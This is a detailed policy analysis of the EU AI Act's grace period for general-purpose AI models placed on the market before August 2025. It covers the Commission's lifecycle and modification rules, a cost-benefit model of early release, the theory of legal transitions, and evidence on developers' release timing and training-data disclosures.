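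According to Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025), the 2025 proposal to amend the Act would let a company keep supplying further units of an older high-risk system only if they were identical and the design stayed unchanged. A provider of a legacy model, by contrast, can change nearly everything except the pre-training run.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's interpretation, but its ruling would probably come too late to matter. Only the Commission enforces these duties, and it is unlikely to bring a case that contradicts its own guidelines. If a company that builds on a legacy model complained to the AI Office about missing documentation and went to court after a refusal, the proceedings would very likely outlast the grace period. The greater risk for providers is that the Commission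 changes its interpretation, since it reserves the right in paragraph 116 to amend or withdraw the guidelines. A provider that had relied on the published text would then have a good argument against a fine for the earlier period, but not for continuing as before.

The argument that an updated model inherits legacy status is strong for ordinary updates. For very large updates, it depends heavily on paragraphs 23 and 109, and a court reading the Act afresh might well disagree.

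### The argument that every modified version should inherit the date

Simmons & Simmons made a broader argument on 1 July 2025, before the final guidelines came out. It wanted the Commission to extend the grace period to every modified version of a legacy model, including versions made by other companies. Its reasoning was about what the rule ought to be:

1. Legislators gave providers of existing models extra time because working out what the Act requires, and then doing it, takes a lot of effort.
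2. Documentation for a modified model depends on documentation for the original, which may not exist until 2027.
3. Any line between minor and substantial modifications would be arbitrary and hard to apply, particularly for companies that did not build the original.
4. All modified versions should therefore have the original's deadline.

Simmons & Simmons added that early duties would fall on many small businesses and discourage them from adapting models. It also warned that claimants could sue a company over its modified version while the original provider was still protected, although it is doubtful whether private parties can rely on these duties.

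The second step is only partly right. Under paragraph 68 of the guidelines, a third party that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need cover only the data it added, so it can meet these duties without help from the original provider. But the European Commission sets no such limit on the systemic-risk duties in paragraph 71. A company that heavily modifies a large legacy model has to assess the risks of the whole resulting model, and it may have to do so before the original provider is required to explain to anyone how the original works.

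The European Commission responded to the third step by still setting a threshold, and a high one, at a third of the original compute. Simmons & Simmons had called it farcical for a tweak to a few parameters to trigger duties, but such a tweak uses far less compute than that. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, third parties become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

How exceptional such a modification is depends on the size of the original model. If the original took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, using more than a third of that compute would require about 6,400 chips running for a month, assuming each has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent of it. For an original of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 64 chips would be enough, and a medium-sized company could rent that many. The worry about smaller businesses is therefore somewhat justified for small models, which also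 carry the lightest duties.

The Commission gave Simmons & Simmons what it asked for on providers' changes to their own models, but not on changes by third parties. The lifecycle in paragraph 23 includes only development by or on behalf of the provider, so a third party cannot use paragraph 109 to claim the original model's date. Clifford Chance noted that the Commission avoids expressly calling a third party's version a new model, but concluded that the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes a legacy model after the cut-off.

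### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a provider trains a base model with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in June 2025. It then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for post-training and releases the result under a new name on 2 March 2026. On the same day, an unrelated company releases its own version of the June model, which it modified using 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Who modifies the June model | Added compute | Share of original | Result under the guidelines | Modifier's duties for the new version begin |
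| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original provider | 1.5 × 10^25 | 75% | Same model, now at 3.5 × 10^25 | 2 August 2027 |
| Third party | 0.7 × 10^25 | 35% | Third party becomes a provider | 2 March 2026 |
| Third party making a smaller change | 0.6 × 10^25 | 30% | Third party normally does not become a provider | Never, as a model provider |

The third party's change is less than half the size of the provider's, but its duties begin 17 months earlier. Those duties include the systemic-risk duties, because under paragraph 70 the Commission presumes that a heavily modified version of a model with systemic risk also poses systemic risk. Under the April draft, both companies would have passed the limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would presumably have owed the duties from March 2026.

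The European Commission treats third parties separately because, it argues in paragraph 65, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by somebody else will change the model's risks. The modifier should therefore assess them. This works well outside the grace period, because the original provider is already responsible for its own updates and the one-third criterion identifies when another company should share that responsibility. During the grace period, however, the original provider does not yet have the duties on which this arrangement depends.

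If the third party cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, paragraph 64 replaces the usual limit with a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the example, the limit would fall from 0.67 × 10^25 to 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and even the smaller modification in the table would exceed it. Providers of legacy models do not yet have to give technical information to companies that build on those models, so a provider that does not disclose the training compute can cause its customers' duties to apply earlier.

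A third party that started from the provider's stronger March release, however, could make the same modification without becoming a provider, assuming the Commission counts the provider's later training as part of the original. That release took 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train in total, and the modification's 0.7 × 10^25 is only 20 per cent of that.

It is not always obvious who has modified a model. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. If the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, the Commission might attribute the customer's 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP to the provider, and the fine-tuned model would then keep its legacy status. CADE reports that, under the AI Office's later answers, responsibility also depends on the degree of modification and on operational control. A third party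 could get a similar result by doing the work under contract for the original provider and having the provider release the model.

The Commission also does not specify whether the compute from a third party's successive modifications is added together, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In the example, three rounds of 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP would each use 12.5 per cent of the original compute, but 37.5 per cent together.

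Compute is also only an indication. The underlying test, in paragraph 62, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) mentions institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. A third party at 30 per cent could therefore still meet the test. The Commission applies the test only to third parties, so the original provider at 75 per cent does not face it.

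### A legacy model that passes 10^25 FLOP later

Suppose instead that a provider released a model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in May 2025, below the threshold for systemic risk. In 2026 the provider trains the model further with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. One disadvantage of the lifecycle rule for the provider is that all of this compute belongs to one model, so it cannot treat the update as a separate model of 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under the threshold.

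It is less clear when the systemic-risk duties begin. In paragraph 31, the European Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify the Commission if they cross the threshold. Under paragraph 27, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition. Neither paragraph has an exception for legacy models. But Article 111(3) defers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" for any general-purpose model that was on the market before the cutoff date, and it does not require the model to have posed systemic risk by then.

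The wording favours the provider, which would have until August 2027 to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The purpose of a grace period supports the opposite reading, because such periods are usually meant to give companies time to adapt what they have already built. In August 2025 this company had not built a model with systemic risk, and it chose to create one after the duties were in force. A careful provider would notify the Commission when it crossed the threshold, which takes little effort and avoids the dispute.

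Under the April draft, the added 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded the limit of roughly 0.3 × 10^25 and created a distinct model, so the duties would probably have applied on release. The draft would also have missed some models, because a provider that added 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP could have passed 10^25 in total while staying below the limit for a distinct model.

The final text is weaker on third parties than the AI Office's April proposal, which would have applied the systemic-risk duties to anyone whose modification took a model past 10^25 FLOP in total, provided they could be expected to know the original's compute. The Commission left this rule out of the final section on third parties. If a third party adds 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP to the May model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the modification is only 31 per cent of the original's compute. The third party is therefore not a provider under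 the one-third criterion, and the original provider did not make the change. There may then be nobody responsible for the systemic risks of a model above the threshold, unless the Commission decides that the modification was significant despite its size.

### Continued pre-training, distillation and new runs

The lifecycle rule is easiest to apply when a provider fine-tunes a finished model. It is harder to apply to continued pre-training, in which the provider resumes training on a large body of general data. Suppose the provider of the June model resumes training with 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute it used originally. This work is downstream of the first run, so on a literal reading of paragraph 23 it produces the same model. But it also meets the Commission's definition of a large pre-training run, because it uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities.

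The word "foundational" in that definition probably favours the provider, since the later run builds on an existing foundation. But a court or a sceptical official could reasonably conclude that a run twice the size of the first has replaced the foundation. The European Commission's April draft stated that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final text does not repeat this, so readers must infer it from the rule that a lifecycle begins with such a run. That inference is safe only if the run starts from scratch rather than from old weights. A model given a modest amount of further training on recent data almost certainly remains the same model, but this becomes harder to defend as the new run gets larger relative to the old one.

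Providers can also use old weights as the starting point for a bigger model. In paragraph 121, the European Commission requires them to include the compute used to produce the old weights when they estimate the bigger model's total, but this requirement doesn't determine whether the bigger model counts as a new model.

Distillation raises a different problem because the new model (the student) may share no weights with the old one (the teacher). For example, a provider might train a small student on the outputs of its legacy model and release the student in 2026. In paragraph 23, the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that led it to define a model broadly, which suggests that the student can belong to the teacher's lifecycle. But if the student had its own large pre-training run, it has its own lifecycle, and training on a legacy model's outputs should not change that.

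Paragraph 122 of the Commission's rules for counting compute excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission considered that the two might be the same model or different ones. A provider might therefore try to claim the parent's release date while leaving out the parent's compute. If the parent took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the distilled model took 0.3 × 10^25, accepting both claims would give the distilled model legacy status until August 2027 and also exempt it from the systemic-risk duties. The Commission should not accept both, because if the two are the same model, the parent's pre-training is part of that model's own training.

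Distilling in the other direction may be more useful to a developer. A company could train a much stronger model in 2026, keep it for research, and use its outputs to post-train the legacy model from June 2025. The updated model would still come from the old pre-training run, so it would remain the same model under paragraph 23. Its compute total would include the compute used to generate the training examples, unless they were publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. The company could thus give customers much of the stronger model's ability while keeping the legacy model's deadline. The guidelines set no limit on how much ability can be transferred this way, though there are technical limits to how much an older and perhaps smaller model can absorb.

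A model trained from scratch is the clearest case of a new model, even if it is sold under an old name. If the provider trains one in 2026 and offers it as "version 1.1" of the June model, or quietly substitutes it behind the same API, it has a new lifecycle and a new release date. The duties apply from the day it becomes available in the EU. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the European Commission, often before training is complete, so the false label would conceal a second breach, the failure to notify. Under paragraph 45, the Commission can fine the provider for that failure and designate the model as posing systemic risk.

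### Which relabelling providers can use

Providers may present heavy post-training as an update to a legacy model and keep the 2027 deadline, even if they market the result under a new name. Under the Commission's definition, the model is not new, though customers might disagree if the 2026 release can do work that the 2025 release could not. California's SB 53, by contrast, attaches some duties to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, so a developer there cannot avoid those duties just by showing that the version derives from an older model.

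A provider may not give a model from a new pre-training run an older model's date. A third party may not claim a legacy date for a version that took more than a third of the original compute, but it can use a lot of compute below that threshold without becoming a provider. Whether very large continued pre-training runs and distilled students with some pre-training of their own count as the same model is still debatable, and a provider that claims legacy status for either takes a real legal risk.

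Outsiders will struggle to tell the permitted cases from the forbidden ones, because names and version numbers don't reliably show whether two releases came from the same training run. They will depend heavily on what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about their releases. Providers of legacy models do not yet have to prepare the technical documentation that would settle the question. The Commission has been able to demand training records since August 2026, but it first needs some reason to suspect that the version on sale has a different origin from the one its provider claims.

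## Whether releasing before the deadline pays

The grace period is probably worth too little to justify releasing a large commercial model that isn't ready. It can still be reason enough to release early if the model is nearly finished, or if a small early release lets better versions keep the earlier date.

### A decision rule

A developer that cares only about money should bring a release forward if C + P > L.

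C is the compliance cost that releasing earlier avoids or postpones. It includes the full amount of any cost avoided permanently, but only the value of the delay for a cost that is postponed. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, postponing a €1 million cost for two years is worth about €174,000. C excludes work that the developer needs for its other models anyway.

P is the expected penalty avoided, or the chance of a fine multiplied by its likely size. Adding P and C in full would count the same duty twice, because a developer that would do all the compliance work faces little risk of a fine, and one that would skip the work saves nothing on it by releasing early.

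L is the loss from releasing too soon, for example when bugs put customers off, minus the profit from the extra days of sales. If the model is already finished, L can be negative, in which case the developer should release it early regardless of the legal deadline.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a rough estimate of C. It puts the cost of compliance at about €980,000 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, or 0.42 per cent of a €234 million investment. This consists of €483,000 for internal evaluations (five extra staff for four months, at San Francisco salaries), €138,000 for an external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. About €330,000 of the last item is for a quality management system that a company can use for all its models, which leaves roughly €650,000 for work on the model itself.

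The Future Society based these figures on a stricter draft of the Act and used them to argue for stronger rules. It did not separately estimate the costs of copyright compliance or incident reporting. Such estimates can also be badly wrong. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, a researcher asked chatbots to act as compliance officers under a Californian risk-assessment rule, and two of them projected 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, against an official figure of 120. This is weak evidence about the true cost, but it is a reason to test the rule with a figure several times higher.

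Suppose Model B's provider can release on 1 August 2025 instead of 9 August. All figures here except the €650,000 are illustrative. The provider expects the model to earn €200 million in profit and plans to retire it before August 2027, so releasing early saves the whole €650,000. The provider also estimates a 2 per cent chance that an oversight would lead to a €10 million fine, and avoiding that risk is worth another €200,000. The total gain is €850,000. If rushing the release reduces the model's profit by 1 per cent, the provider loses €2 million and should wait. Releasing early pays only if it reduces profit by less than about 0.4 per cent.

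If the provider keeps the model on sale past August 2027, it only postpones the compliance cost, and the gain falls to about €310,000. If compliance costs five times the estimate and the provider retires the model by then, the gain rises to €3.45 million, which makes rushing the release worthwhile.

The loss also depends on how far the developer moves the date. A developer that brings a release forward by eight days might lose almost nothing, while one planning an October release would have had to give up two months of testing. The grace period should therefore mostly affect models that were due within a few weeks after the cut-off.

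### What keeps the gain small

A developer that soon releases another model from a new training run has to build its compliance processes for that model anyway. If the next release comes three months after the cut-off, an exemption for the earlier model postpones the €330,000 quality management system by three months, a delay worth less than €8,000. Staff who have learned to document and evaluate the new model can do the same work on the older one more cheaply.

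Because enforcement started late, an early release avoids at most one year of exposure to fines, which reduces P. That year still carries some risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the office then sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. It expected providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by then. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it can learn of a breach without inspecting every model.

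Developers that signed the Code of Practice have already committed to much of the compliance work. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised them a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. Both make it easier to release a model after the deadline, so signatories have less to gain from releasing before it.

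Signing seems to have had less effect on disclosure of training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, covered 39 models, 18 of them from signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories were more transparent overall, but almost entirely because they better documented how customers may use their models. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. The comparison can't isolate the effect of signing, since most signatories sell access through an API and need usage policies anyway. But it suggests that the Code has not yet produced the disclosures that a developer with doubtful training data would most want to postpone.

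### How many legacy models will still be on sale in August 2027

Developers replace commercial models quickly. One can estimate how many legacy models will last until the 2027 deadline using the retirement schedules in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's Gemini API release notes. The table covers text-generating models that the companies sell through their own standard APIs, as of early December 2026.

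| Company | Last legacy models on its own API | End of access | Where access may continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | Dedicated capacity for some customers |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Amazon and Google cloud services that set their own dates |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None announced | Gemini API |

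The only candidate is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released on 22 July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. On 1 December 2026, Google stopped serving the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and began routing their requests to newer models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, confirms that Flash-Lite remains available.

The absence of an end date is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite will last until the deadline. On 18 September 2026 Google wrote that it would serve all the 2.5 models "until further notice", and it deprecated Pro and Flash about six weeks later. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user on Google's developer forum pointed out that the company's cloud platform listed 20 October 2026 for the model. To reach the deadline, Flash-Lite would have to last just over two years. Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted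 about 16 months, and each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly a year. But small, cheap models can last longer. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 about 25 months after the date in its name.

At most one of these companies' legacy models will therefore probably still be on general sale through their own APIs on 2 August 2027. Retirement dates can move, though. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six for generally available models. It had earlier restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users complained, then removed it again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic hopes to make its retired models publicly available again at some point. If it does so in the EU after the deadline, it will very likely have to bring them into compliance.

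The estimate also counts models by name, so it misses any later versions that keep legacy status under the lifecycle rule.

The sooner a model is retired, the less time the grace period can make a difference. Claude Opus 4.1 has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, three days after the cut-off. Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026, three days after the Commission's power to fine began. Even if Opus 4.1 counted as a new model, legacy status would have spared Anthropic only three days of exposure to fines for the model on its own platforms.

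But a developer that retires a legacy model before August 2027 may never have to do the compliance work it postponed. In the Model B example, avoiding that work raises the gain from €310,000 to €850,000.

### What makes the gain larger

Copyright risk may matter more than the cost of paperwork. A training-content summary costs little to write, but it could help publishers decide whom to sue. If publishing the summary raised the chance of a €200 million copyright loss by one percentage point, avoiding publication would be worth €2 million. In the example, that would raise the gain from early release to €2.85 million and make it worthwhile.

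This advantage shrinks if the developer's next model was trained on the same websites, because that model's summary will list them. It is largest for a developer that used a risky source for the older model and has since stopped using that source. A publisher with other evidence can also sue without waiting for a summary.

A developer with only one model cannot share its compliance costs across releases, so Model B's provider would save the full €980,000 if it had no other models. Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small developer's investment. The Future Society estimated the share at 1.34 per cent for a model of 10^24 FLOP but only 0.07 per cent at 10^26, because the cost hardly grows with the size of the model. The final Act narrows this gap, since a model of 10^24 FLOP normally has no systemic-risk duties. For a model of that size, documentation and quality management alone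 come to about 0.59 per cent of investment.

Open-weight models have no retirement date that their developers can enforce, so they can benefit from the whole grace period. According to *MÖVE*, open-weight releases were more common among developers that had not signed the Code, so the models that last longest often come from the developers that have made the fewest commitments. However, open-weight developers also risk more by rushing a release, because they cannot recall weights that other people have copied, whereas a company can quickly repair a faulty model behind its API.

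The lifecycle rule probably adds the most to the gain from releasing early. If Model B's provider released three major updates before August 2027, and each would otherwise have needed €300,000 of evaluation, legacy status would save another €900,000. The rule also reduces the loss from releasing early, because a token release like the one in the Lisbon example can secure the early release date for a finished version launched later. If the token release costs €100,000, even a gain of €310,000 justifies it, provided the release holds up legally.

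Few developers could have planned around this in 2025, because the Commission published its final interpretation about two weeks before the cut-off and the April draft had suggested the opposite. If a future law uses the same rule, developers will have more time to take advantage of it.

### Delaying or withholding an EU release

Developers can also respond to the Act by launching later in Europe than elsewhere, or by not launching there at all. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of Model B's €200 million profit, spread evenly over 16 months. Each month of delay then costs the provider €2.5 million. Avoiding the compliance cost and the risk of a fine would save it about a third of that, so compliance costs alone will rarely justify even a month's delay.

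The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company with large sales in the United States and few in Europe could risk more in fines than it earns from European customers. It might reasonably wait until it understands what the AI Office expects.

A model released in the EU after 1 August 2025 missed the grace period, so a developer with unfinished paperwork in July 2025 had a reason to release there sooner. After the cut-off, delaying a release gave the developer time to finish the paperwork but no exemption.

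*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists staying out of the EU market as one way companies might follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance could add as much as 17 per cent to development costs, which would be a much stronger reason to stay out than 0.42 per cent. An increase that large is plausible for a cheap AI system, but hardly for a model that costs hundreds of millions of euros.

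Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, so they argue partly from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops outside the rules. Withholding a model less clearly defeats the law's purpose. If nobody in the EU can use the model, Europeans lose its benefits but are also less exposed to its risks. Withholding defeats that purpose more clearly if a company keeps the model formally outside the EU while Europeans still depend on its output.

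### The economic theory of legal transitions

Economists and legal scholars have long debated whether governments should protect people from changes in the law. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) argues that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other business risk. Companies normally bear the risk that demand will fall or a competitor will improve, which gives them a reason to prepare. If they expect the government to cover their losses from new rules, they prepare less and invest too much in activities that the rules will restrict.

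On this view, a developer that expects relief for older training data has less reason to respect publishers' refusals while it is still collecting data. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental policy, similarly concludes that exemptions for existing users remove the incentive to reduce harm before regulation arrives.

The argument assumes that companies can foresee legal change and that the change will be an improvement. Large AI developers could probably foresee this one, because they employ lawyers who followed the Act, and its text was final a year before the model duties applied. But they collected some of the data for their legacy models before the rules were settled, and relief cannot change what they had already done. People disagree about whether the Act is an improvement. Kaplow's comparison with ordinary business risk also fits a rich company with many products better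 than a start-up that could fail if one model became unlawful.

Shavell (2008) argues for some exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. Suppose a new rule requires factories to fit a filter that costs €60 and prevents €100 of harm. An older factory already has a filter that prevents €70 of harm. Replacing it would cost €60 but prevent only another €30 of harm, so it is better to leave the old filter in place. In general, an exemption makes sense if complying would cost more than the additional harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, by contrast, companies pay for the harm they cause, so they can make this comparison themselves.

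The factory's position depends on its having complied with an earlier rule. AI developers mostly had no earlier AI-specific duties, although some already tested their models voluntarily. Adjustment costs also vary greatly between the Act's duties. Retraining a finished model on different data is extremely expensive, so Shavell's argument supports some relief there. Evaluating a model or reporting an incident costs about the same whether the model dates from July or September 2025, yet the Act postpones these duties too. The argument is stronger for models close to retirement. Claude Opus 4 had less than eleven months left on Anthropic's API at the cut-off, so new documentation had little time to benefit anyone.

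Shavell's basic comparison also takes the existing stock of products as given. Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* (2009) examines what happens when companies can add to that stock before the rule is in place. If a government plans to give pollution rights to existing polluters, for example, companies may pollute more to earn a larger share. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* analyses the same problem for a firm that expects a future market in a natural resource, and finds that traditional grandfathering produces the worst distortion.

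Both works concern rights that grow with past use. Legacy status for an AI model, by contrast, is all or nothing. A developer secures it with one qualifying release before the date and gains no further exemption by selling more copies. The distortion should therefore be smaller than in pollution or fishing, and mostly limited to the timing of releases.

To fix this, Nash proposes basing the exemption on activity from before companies knew about the rule, as a lookback date does. The AI Act instead announced its cut-off a year in advance. A lookback date works best if companies don't expect it, and Nash warns that governments that use one repeatedly must keep changing their criteria. The few large AI developers all watch the same legislatures, so they would probably learn the pattern quickly.

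## What developers released and disclosed around the deadlines

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together released one general text model in the two weeks before the cut-off and three in the week after it. If developers had valued legacy status highly, they would probably have released an unusually large number of models in late July 2025.

### Releases around 2 August 2025

The table lists the main text models these four companies released between May and October 2025, excluding previews and specialised models. The dates are announcement dates, so a model may have reached the EU market a little later.

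| Date | Developer | Release | Distance from the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 72 days before |
| 17 June | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, stable versions | 46 days before |
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 | 24 days before |
| 22 July | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 days before |
| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models | 3 days after |
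| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 days after |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 5 days after |
| 19 September | xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 48 days after |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 days after |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 days after |

To be sure of legacy status, OpenAI would have had to release GPT-5 six days earlier and gpt-oss four days earlier. On 11 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that gpt-oss had been due the following week but that the company was postponing it for more safety tests. The delay moved its release from before the cut-off to after it.

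The intervals between releases also look ordinary, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fitted in an extra release before August. Anthropic took 87 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4, another 75 to Opus 4.1 and 55 more to Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI took 113 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 97 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

Ten releases are too few to rule out a small effect, such as one company moving one model forward by a week. If the releases had fallen at random over the six months, the chance of at least one landing in the last fortnight before the cut-off would have been about 55 per cent, so the timing of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is unsurprising. Three releases in that fortnight would have looked suspicious, because chance alone would produce three or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Three did land in the fortnight that began on 2 August, but nobody has proposed a reason for developers to rush releases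 just after the duties begin. Releases also aren't independent of each other, because companies watch their rivals.

The three near misses are better evidence than the counts. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic did not think legacy status was worth releasing these models a few days earlier. But a company has no reason to hurry if it expects a new release to count as a version of an older model. Anthropic could have regarded Opus 4.1 as a later version of Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May, and it might have been right under the Commission's lifecycle rule. The absence of early releases is therefore not evidence against relabelling, and may even be a result of it.

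### The two American dates

In the 50 days before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same four companies released six main models: GPT-5.1 (12 November), Grok 4.1 (17 November), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) and Gemini 3 Flash (17 December). Their next comparable release was Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February.

This is roughly what early release would look like, but the timing has other possible explanations. OpenAI's timing stands out most, because GPT-5.2 came only a few weeks after GPT-5.1, as *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* notes. But Google had released Gemini 3 Pro 23 days before GPT-5.2, which gave OpenAI a good commercial reason to hurry. Releases followed a similar pattern the winter before, when no comparable law was about to take effect. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, Google released the first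 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December, and January was then quiet for these companies until OpenAI released o3-mini on the 31st. Developers apparently like to finish work before the holidays. They also had little to gain from releasing models before the California law took effect, because many of its duties apply to developers regardless of when their models were released.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so releases before and after that date cannot yet be compared. The comparison will have the same weakness as the Californian one, because both laws take effect at New Year. If many models are released in November and December 2026, developers could be releasing early because of the law, following the usual rush before the holidays, or both.

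Choosing which releases to count can also easily create the appearance of a fixed schedule. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Both gaps are exactly 133 days, but this list leaves out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in between.

The EU date is the most useful of the three for detecting early release, because it came in midsummer and the law treated models released before and after it very differently. There is no visible sign of early release around that date.

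### The dispute over GPT-5

Relabelling is harder to test because it depends on how companies classify their models, which they rarely explain publicly. The best available evidence is the training-content summaries, which should each identify the model, give the date it reached the EU market and say whether it modifies an earlier model.

Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had apparently come out without such a summary or a copyright policy, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which commits companies to a copyright policy.

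Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a digital policy think tank, found that by December Google had also released Gemini 3, and Mistral its 3-series models, without summaries on the Commission's template. Google, Mistral and OpenAI had each instead published a short passage about training data. OpenAI's was a single sentence mentioning public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Open Future observed that OpenAI and Google had done much the same for earlier models, before any duty applied.

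Whether OpenAI was breaking the law depends on how it trained GPT-5. If OpenAI trained it from scratch, the summary was due on 7 August 2025. If OpenAI built it from the pre-training run of a model already on the EU market, such as GPT-4o, it had a good argument for waiting until August 2027. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that Commission officials were still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately.

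OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly how it classifies GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, but its later documents contain some hints. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers GPT-5.2 and all subsequent releases in that model's lifecycle, which leaves out the two earlier models. It also lists GPT-5, separately from the GPT-4 family, among the general-purpose models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-5.2. OpenAI issued GPT-5.1's system card, a report on safety testing, as an addendum to GPT-5's, as the links in the GPT-5.2 system card show.

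OpenAI therefore seems to group GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 and to treat GPT-5.2 as new. This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI regards GPT-5 as new or as a continuation of a legacy model. A system card is a safety document, and it may list GPT-5 separately from the GPT-4 family only because their product names differ.

### What OpenAI's summaries rule out

OpenAI was much clearer about its later models. In the GPT-5.2 summary, it wrote that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It repeated this wording and the clause about later releases in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and gave each model its own date of arrival on the EU market.

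A company that wanted the 2027 deadline for older models would have described GPT-5.2 as a version of a product it sold before August 2025, or given that product's date as the date of placement. OpenAI denied any such link and so gave up its best argument for the later deadline. It also in effect conceded that the GPT-5.2 summary was due on 11 December 2025, more than seven months before the date on the document.

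| Model | On the EU market | Earliest known date on a summary | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days late |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 64 days late |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | One day early |

The dates in the third column may not show when a summary was first published, because the template records when the provider last updated it. OpenAI's current summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, but AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an evaluation by a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found an earlier version dated 26 June. OpenAI still labels the July version "v1". OpenAI may also have published an earlier summary for GPT-5.2 that nobody noticed, though an independent count in July found only the one for GPT-5.5.

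The gaps between release and disclosure still shrink noticeably. OpenAI's disclosure was months late for a model it released before the Commission could impose fines, and on time for one it released a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 has the same date as the model's EU release, ten days before those powers began. For these models, the date fines became possible seems to have mattered more than the date the duty to disclose began.

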